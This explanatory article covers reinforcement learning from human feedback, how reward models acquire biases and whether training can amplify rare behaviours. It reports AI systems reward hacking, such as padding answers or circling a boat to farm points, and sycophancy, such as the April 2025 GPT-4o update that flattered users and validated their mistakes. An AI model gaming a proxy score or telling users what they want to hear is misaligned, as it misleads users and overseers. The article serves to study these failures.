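# How reinforcement learning exploits the biases of learned reward models, and whether it can amplify rare behaviours

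## What is a learned reward model, and what does it mean to exploit its biases?

Companies that build chat assistants usually use reinforcement learning as the last stage of training. The language model writes answers, a second network (the reward model) scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so its scores reflect which answers people prefer, and those are not always the better ones. Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference among these people into a conspicuous habit in the finished assistant.

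*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) gives an example involving the verb "underscore". Juzek and Ward gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts and had each version continue them. The base version, which had learned only to continue text, used the verb 4.3 times per million words. The Instruct version, which Meta had also trained on human preferences, used it 124.9 times per million. Juzek and Ward then showed paid raters pairs of abstracts with nearly the same length and content, one of which contained many words that the Instruct version favours. The raters chose that one 52.4 per cent of the time, a preference so slight that few of them can have noticed it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Meta used a closely related method for Llama 3 and the Instruct version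 had also learned from written demonstrations. But it does show that a rare word can become much more common after further training, which raises the question of whether reinforcement learning can make a behaviour common when it hardly appears in the text from which a model first learned.

### From raw text to a trained policy

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous corpus, and so learns to assign a probability to every possible continuation of any text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it to imitate good answers to sample prompts. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, needed only about 10,000 such examples, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model.

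Next, people compare. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a rater marks the better one. The developers take a copy of the language model, make it output a single number instead of text, and train it to agree with the raters. That copy is the reward model, and InstructGPT's learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts. The usual training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B on prompt x to be σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the rater preferred A, the loss for that pair is

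loss = −ln σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, and it shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent preference for the higher-scoring answer. Juzek and Ward measured a 52.4 per cent preference for the wordier abstract, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.1. A reward model that matched those raters' preferences perfectly would score the wordier abstract higher by roughly that much, even though its content was no better. An undeserved increase of this kind is a reward bonus, written Δ.

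Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, which the literature calls the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For each prompt, the policy generates one or more responses, called rollouts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt, from each score to get the rollout's advantage. It then updates the policy to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts, so a behaviour that became slightly more likely in one round appears more often in the next, where it can be reinforced again.

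Developers rarely want the highest score at any cost. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model and y a response that the policy writes. The first term is the average score. The second charges the policy for drifting: KL divergence averages, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of how much likelier each has become than it was under the starting model. A response that has become ten times likelier counts for 2.3 nats. The coefficient β sets the price of a nat, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. (Some papers, among them Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put 1/β in that place, so that their large β means a weak penalty.) The objective has an exact solution, a reweighting of the starting model's probabilities by reward.

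Current recipes repeat and reorder these steps. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe that Lambert describes, uses about a million demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts. By 2026 the leading assistants go through many rounds of training, so a round often starts with a model that an earlier round produced, including any habits it picked up there.

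### Four ways to push on a preference signal

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO estimates the baseline with an additional network, the value function, and limits how much a single batch can change the probability of any token. It takes a lot of compute. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, puts InstructGPT's PPO stage at 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning.

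Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a value function. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group gives no reward signal for training.

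Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor rollouts. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course text, explains that DPO rewrites the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so that the preference pairs train the policy directly. The drawback, according to Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, is that the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. Meta used DPO for Llama 3.

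Best-of-N draws N responses from the starting model, without training it, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N therefore selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. Researchers often use best-of-N as a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute.

### Learned rewards and verifiable ones

A reward can also come from a fixed check instead of a learned network. For mathematics and code, developers can check a response against a known answer or a test suite and reward it if it passes. Because this kind of verifiable reward depends only on whether the response passes, it doesn't favour words such as "underscore".

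The check is narrow, though. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test of the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning. And no fixed check can measure the quality of a letter of condolence. For that, developers need a learned score, from human raters or from another AI model acting as judge. If the judge is an AI model, the score inherits its blind spots.

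A learned reward model also has to score responses that no rater saw. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, and raters compare only a tiny fraction of them. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones raters compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate, as Pan and colleagues explain. Even a small rewording produces a sequence that is probably not in the reward model's training data, which helps to explain why near-identical answers can get very different scores.

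### Bias, reward hacking and overoptimisation

Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any answer that ends with a bulleted summary, whether or not the summary helps. A reward-model bias is a feature like this one, which raises the score without raising true quality to match. The bias belongs to the reward model and exists before any policy has trained against it. In their analysis of sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, Shapira and colleagues write that optimisation can amplify such a bias but does not create it.

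Now a policy trains against that reward model, and summaries go from appearing in 5 per cent of its answers to 90 per cent, including answers to questions that needed only one line. The policy is now reward hacking, which means obtaining a high proxy reward (the score used in training) in ways that do not serve the true objective. Its answers may still be better overall than before training, because the same run also taught it to follow instructions. If the run continues and the answers get worse on balance while the score keeps rising, the policy has entered overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model also scores better on new prompts, but the score is a flawed measure of the true objective.

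Usage in the literature is looser. Wang and colleagues list overoptimisation among the near-synonyms of reward hacking. They use "feature-level exploitation" for the kind most relevant here, in which a policy amplifies surface traits, such as length or deference, that go with high scores but do not cause good answers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the scoring rule itself rewards the wrong thing and cases where the rule is reasonable but a bug in the environment lets the agent get around it. Reward-model biases belong to the first group, though the paper describes the boundary as fuzzy. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, uses the term more strictly, only when pursuing the proxy makes the system worse at the true objective once its behaviour moves outside some reference range. By that definition, the policy that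 adds needless summaries is not reward hacking until its answers get worse.

### Three things that "rare" can mean

How often a behaviour occurs in the pre-training corpus, the measure people usually have in mind, is a poor guide to how often the finished model produces it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the Instruct version produced none and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 10.62. The paper assumes that the companies' corpora are broadly similar and attributes the difference to training on human feedback. That is an inference, since the companies do not publish their full training recipes, but the two Llama versions alone show that a habit can change a lot after pre-training.

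The starting rate, p0, is the probability that the model shows the behaviour on the training prompts when reinforcement learning begins. Supervised fine-tuning may already have moved it away from the corpus rate. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 had learned from its demonstrations and found that later training stages strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but did not generally remove them.

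The prompt also affects how often a behaviour appears at the start of training. Suppose that one technical explanation in a million in the corpus compares something to an otter. A system prompt (the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message) now asks the model to explain everything playfully, through animals. It does not mention otters, but the model has to pick some animal, and perhaps one answer in fifty picks an otter. If 5 per cent of the training prompts carry that instruction, the average starting rate is one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the corpus rate. At that rate, 100,000 rollouts would include about 100 otter comparisons for the reward model to score. These numbers are invented, but a behaviour can be similarly concentrated under one prompt in practice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a "Nerdy" persona produced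 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, though by then training had already rewarded the habit under that persona.

The corpus still matters. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on records of a puzzle game, so they knew exactly what the corpus contained. After two failed attempts with the usual tool, a model switched to the other tool about as often as the players in the corpus did at the same point. A behaviour's frequency in matching situations carries over to the model, and a count over the whole corpus can hide that frequency.

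The probability of one exact string is different from the probability of a feature that many strings share. If a model gives each token in a 200-token response a probability of one half, that exact response has a probability of about 10^(−60), and nobody will ever sample it twice. By this measure, even an ordinary long response is extremely rare. But many responses contain a comparison to an otter, and the probability of that feature is the sum of their probabilities, which may well be 1 per cent. The reward bonuses that matter in training mostly attach to features. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes nonsense strings that earn high scores, but notes that the reward hacking researchers have observed works mainly through meaningful surface features. This is to be expected if a particular string of gibberish has no realistic chance of appearing in a rollout.

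### Two opposed intuitions

Rare behaviours may be hard for reinforcement learning to amplify, because an update can only raise the probability of something the policy wrote. A behaviour that never appears in a rollout never receives an advantage, and it can lose probability to common behaviours that do. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw both effects in their puzzle world. When the corpus showed the right switch of tools in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training cut its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. But with four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level, so rarity does not reliably prevent amplification. Their reward was also all-or-nothing, so many groups of rollouts gave no training signal, whereas a learned reward model gives graded scores that differ within almost every group.

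The opposite view rests on cases where optimisers have exploited flawed rewards, and on a theorem. Lambert calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that tends to extract whatever reward is available. One example is a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores them well. The best-known case appeared in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent steering a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting blocks along the course and, as DeepMind (2020) describes it, ended up going in circles to hit the same blocks instead of finishing the race. The theorem concerns pairs of rewards, which are unhackable if raising one never lowers the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, across all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, so any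 useful but imperfect proxy can be hacked.

However, the theorem proves only that a bad policy exists, not that training from a given starting point will reach it. The boat is also weaker evidence than it looks. Its reward was hand-written, and an agent that starts by steering more or less at random will often hit blocks by accident, so the first steps towards circling were never rare. A language model starts out strongly favouring some behaviours and mostly samples those. Whether training can amplify a rare behaviour therefore depends on how small its starting rate, p0, is relative to the number of rollouts. Each standard run in the puzzle world had 102,400 rollouts, so a behaviour with a starting rate of one in 10,000 would turn up about ten times if that rate did not change during training.

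## Where do the biases in reward models come from?

Reward models overrate some features of answers because raters like those features, but they would overrate others even if raters judged every answer correctly. The difference matters for rare behaviours because raters can hardly pass on a preference for something they have never seen.

### Features that raters like

The longest-documented biases are towards longer answers and towards answers that agree with the user. In studies that first circulated in 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers tended to win in preference datasets, and Sharma and colleagues found that people more often chose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. The correlation with length doesn't show how much length itself helps an answer win, though, because longer answers often contain more information.

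Later audits change one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions carried the same traces of rewriting. Three people, four open reward models and three commercial language models judged each pair. The models favoured the list version in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1 per cent.

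The reward models favoured the version with a list about as often as people did. The raters behind their training data also preferred lists, choosing the answer with list formatting 65.5 per cent of the time when the other answer had none. So this preference probably comes from people. Whether it counts as a bias depends on whether lists help readers or only look orderly, and we can't tell that from preference votes.

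For flattery, by contrast, people chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the commercial judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore get more bias towards flattery.

Agreeing with a user's mistake is more serious than praising the question. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions for which a reward model scored the right option highest, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The five reward models they tested favoured the wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Four of the five were close to the state of the art, and one of those four reached 58 per cent.

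For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues compared the reward model scores of 64 answers that endorsed a user's error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. These reward models therefore do not uniformly favour agreement, but the policy trains on each prompt separately, and on a large minority of prompts the reward favoured endorsing the error.

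Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder, or because they share the user's misconception and pick the answer they believe. If the second explanation is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture.

Reward models also give higher scores to confident answers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also scored a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. The form of the hedge may matter, though. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searched 50 scored pairs for features that one reward model might overvalue, and its list includes numerical statements of uncertainty, redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

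Not all reward models still prefer longer answers. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models scored correct solutions to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones. Some of the correct solutions were concise (171 words on average) and others were padded (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

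### Features that only accompany quality

A comparison records which answer won, but not why. Suppose that each pair contains one good answer and one weak one, and that raters pick the good one 80 per cent of the time without caring about vocabulary. The word "notably" happens to occur in 60 per cent of the good answers and 20 per cent of the weak ones. Out of 100 pairs, 48 have the word only in the good answer and 8 only in the weak one. The answer with the word therefore wins 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 8 = 40 of these 56 comparisons and loses 16. A Bradley-Terry model that can see nothing except the word gives it the weight

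w = ln(40/16) ≈ 0.92

The word gets this weight even though it doesn't make an answer better. If the model could also identify the good answer perfectly, the weight would fall to zero, because the word would add no information about which answer wins. Real reward models can identify the good answer only some of the time. If this one had a second clue that identified it three times in four, the best-fitting weight for "notably" would still be about 0.78. The worse a reward model is at judging quality, the more it relies on harmless features like this one.

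The numbers above are invented, but jargon seems to follow the same pattern. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4 per cent of the time, perhaps because knowledgeable answers use technical terms. In pairs rewritten to differ only in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. They disagreed about as often on vagueness. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. People mildly disliked the exaggerated features, so the reward models' preference for them can't be a simple copy of human taste.

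Benchmarks can contain the same accidental patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a standard test set for reward models, for surface features that predict the preferred answer. In the safety questions, every answer with a certain kind of apologetic refusal was the preferred one, and the odds of being preferred were 161 times higher with that wording than without it. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, and the apology comes with the refusal. Markdown headers predicted the preferred answer on factual questions, and a teacherly opening predicted it on mathematics questions. A reward model that relied on such cues would score well on this test.

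A reward model can accidentally learn to favour a single harmless word. In one experiment from *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a reward model gave responses containing "AI" an average score of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for responses without it. Four outside reward models showed no such preference in the same test.

More comparisons of the same kind don't help. In the "notably" example, a million pairs would give the same 0.92, only more precisely. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size. Spurious features also correlate with each other, so a reward model that stops relying on one may rely on another. To separate "notably" from quality, developers need pairs in which the word doesn't accompany higher quality.

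### Conditions that shift many raters at once

Raters make mistakes, and mistakes in random directions tend to cancel over thousands of labels. A shift that pushes many labels the same way doesn't cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the case of raters under psychological strain, who might come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Let f be the fraction of labels that raters give in this state and δ the change in their probability of choosing the validating answer. The overall probability then moves from p to p + fδ. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters and δ is 0.15, an even choice becomes a 53 per cent preference, and the score difference that fits it is

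ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12

This is about the size of the bonus that Juzek and Ward's raters would have given to wordier abstracts.

Shared working conditions also make such a shift harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard formula from survey statistics shows that their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The shift stays the same size, but the estimate of it is much less certain. High agreement among raters doesn't rule out a shift, because people who share a distortion will agree with each other.

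This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence from people who rank chatbot answers, and most of the documented strain comes from content moderation. Evidence from another labelling task shows that labels change with conditions. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts and found that the average number of identical labels they gave in a row rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, while their agreement fell. In preference work, a tired rater who always clicks the longer answer creates a length bias, whereas always clicking the left-hand answer does little harm if the software shuffles the order.

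Raters' choices also depend on how the question is worded and what they believe about the system they are judging. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed people's choices in simulated tasks by rewording the question, and *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) did so by changing what people believed about a self-driving car's abilities. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on psychology to explain this, arguing that people often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from whatever is salient. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when the experimenters had reversed their recorded choice, and standard evaluation metrics did not visibly change when reward models learned from the resulting unstable preferences.

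None of these experiments measures how far an actual chat-preference dataset has shifted, or in which direction. Lambert says the effect of small changes in the rating interface is not well studied, so we can only guess how much bias comes from this source.

### Preferences inherited from the language model

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model and keeps some of its biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants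 of "Freedom".

The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower, with a medium effect size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The pre-trained language models already showed this difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, before any preference training.

Training on preference data reduces the difference, but slowly. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from different base models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training, stabilised about a third of the way through and never closed. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that did not close the gap between either of these and a third family, Qwen. The test uses mostly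 one-word answers, so it may exaggerate how much the base model affects the score of a full paragraph, where the preference data has more influence.

If a reward model gives high scores to text that its own base model assigns high probability, then pre-training makes the policy unlikely to produce behaviours that are rare in the pre-training data and also lowers their reward. The two effects need not occur together if the policy and the reward model come from different model families. For example, a Llama-based reward model could reward a Gemma policy for words that Gemma seldom uses.

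The origin of other biases is less certain. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored answers partly by how typical the wording was of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. The reward models may have inherited this bias or learned it from preference data that those language models wrote. All five also favoured certain positions in a list of options, with deviations of 2 to 28 per cent. Language models that generate text have the same bias, which makes inheritance plausible but does not prove it.

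### Answers unlike the comparison data

If a behaviour is rare at the start, the extrapolation that Pan and colleagues describe begins with the first rollout. The collection of 77,000 pairs contains about 154,000 answers, so a behaviour that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would appear in about 15 of them, almost always in only one answer of a pair. If raters are indifferent to the behaviour, whether it wins seven of those comparisons or ten depends on chance. Ten wins and five losses would give it a weight of ln 2, or about 0.7.

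When the true preference is evenly split, a weight that rests on n such comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√n. That is 0.5 points for n = 15, several times the 0.12 from strained raters, and 0.02 points for a common feature that separates 10,000 pairs. A behaviour that occurs in one answer in a million probably doesn't appear in the collection at all.

The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because a neural network doesn't fit a separate weight for each behaviour. It scores an unfamiliar answer by its resemblance to familiar ones, so raters' broad preferences can lead it to reward a behaviour that never appeared in the comparisons. For example, if raters generally prefer playful writing, the model may give a bonus to an explanation that compares something to an otter, even if they never saw an answer that mentioned one.

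Audits are a poor guide to such bonuses because, as Lamparth and colleagues emphasise, a measured bias depends on the set of answers used as well as on the reward model. Training changes the answers a policy writes, and the same reward model's scores for the new answers may depend much more on a feature that looked harmless in the audit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

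OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI thinks user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

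A change of weights can reverse the direction of training even if no single signal changes. Say the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. With weights of 90 and 10 per cent, flattery loses 0.22 points. With weights of 60 and 40 per cent, it gains 0.02, and training starts to push the other way. (OpenAI has not published its weights, so these are invented.)

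Thumbs data also meets the condition in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since the person who presses the button usually wrote the prompt. The incident fits the conjecture but doesn't test it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the post-mortem doesn't report a training run without the thumbs signal, which would show how much the signal contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy for several reasons. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI launched it because the numbers were positive. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured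 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same approval that training had just rewarded.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said it will treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

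### Which biases attach to rare behaviours?

Chat assistants constantly agree with users, format their answers, elaborate and sound confident, so the policy already samples these behaviours often when training starts. Raters have judged them in thousands of pairs, and the reward bonuses for them, though often modest, are real and repeatable. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was probably a behaviour of this kind, because if one reward signal had been limiting it, the tendency already existed.

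A rare behaviour gets its bonus less systematically, from a resemblance to something raters like, a chance association with good answers, or a few comparisons that happened to favour it. Luck is as likely to produce a penalty as a bonus, but there are many rare behaviours, and training amplifies the ones that get a bonus. If 1,000 of them have accidental weights with a standard error of 0.5, about two dozen will have a bonus of more than one point, which is larger than the bonus for "notably". Shapira and colleagues show that when optimisation is strong, a few rare answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of training.

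Researchers are unlikely to find these bonuses in advance. Most audits start from a feature someone has already thought of. A search like the one in *RewardExplainer* can find unexpected features, but only those that occur in its sample. A sample of 50 pairs has about a 1 per cent chance of including a behaviour that appears in one answer in 10,000.

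## Does a higher reward-model score mean a better model?

A higher score usually does mean a better model at first. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained language models to write summaries, using PPO with KL penalties of different strengths, and had people judge the results. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. Stronger optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that people would prefer them, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

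Developers can't judge a training run by the score it maximises. They need to know how far they can optimise against the reward model before quality falls, and whether a more accurate reward model would let them optimise further. Rare behaviours make both questions harder to answer, because a reward model can be badly wrong about a rare response and still look accurate on average.

### A reward model in place of people

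Tracing the whole rise and fall with human judges would take a great many votes, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of the judges. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the true quality of an answer. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the gold score along the way. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture,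 and the difference in size imitates that.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score climbs early on, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back as d grows. Each method has its own fitted values. For best-of-N the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently. Its gain disappears when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. (The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small d, as Gao and colleagues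 point out.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the gold scores for N up to 60,000 (10 nats).

Larger proxies did better, mainly because β shrank smoothly as they grew. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so with a larger proxy the gold score peaked later and higher but did not rise faster at the start. More data also helped, though the improvement followed no simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked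 at almost the same KL divergence.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

One of their examples shows the failure on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", and best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on individual questions don't follow the formulas closely, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

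### What do more comparisons buy?

The missing formula for data arrived in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, ln M)

where K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence from the starting model that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

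The proof replaces language with a simple selection problem. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The starting model chooses without any information about these rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. A new policy uses M comparisons between responses to choose better, and the question is how far its average gold reward can rise above μ.

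The KL budget gives one ceiling. A standard inequality from information theory says that for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Suppose, for example, that the policy uses only the best 1 per cent of responses. That makes each of them 100 times likelier, which costs ln 100 = 4.6 nats, so the ceiling is 3.0σ. The top 1 per cent of a normal distribution averages 2.7σ above the mean, just within it.

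The data give the other ceiling. M comparisons mention at most 2M different responses, and the policy has learned nothing about the rest, which are worth μ on average. At best it can pick the winner among 2M draws from the normal distribution, and the expected lead of that winner is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)). The logarithm comes from the thin tail of the normal distribution, in which each further step upwards takes many more draws. (In the full theorem only a fraction p of responses suits any given prompt, so pM replaces M.)

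To show that a policy can get close to these ceilings, Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair among them. This uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking, and the policy then takes the best response its KL budget allows. When both K and pM are large, the result is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy, the ranking is based on the share of comparisons each response won, and the growth rate stays the same.

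Under this law, collecting ten times as much data adds only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to ln M. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 3.21 to 3.55, so the achievable gain grows by 11 per cent. The next factor of ten adds 9 per cent. Doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

The law also suggests that a dataset of M comparisons can justify about ln M nats of drift. For 10,000 comparisons that is 9.2 nats, which is also the drift needed to make a response certain when its initial probability was 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, a policy that concentrates on even rarer responses has drifted further than the comparisons can support.

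Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and all 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The fit stayed good when they replaced best-of-N with a reweighting that imitates reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. It was slightly looser, at about 95 per cent, when noise reversed a third of the labels.

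This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy, while √(ln M) fitted the larger proxies better. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, and the smallest dataset covered just two, so some of the early improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more data. Because their fitted curves include a free constant, the 11 per cent above follows from the theory and is not a measurement.

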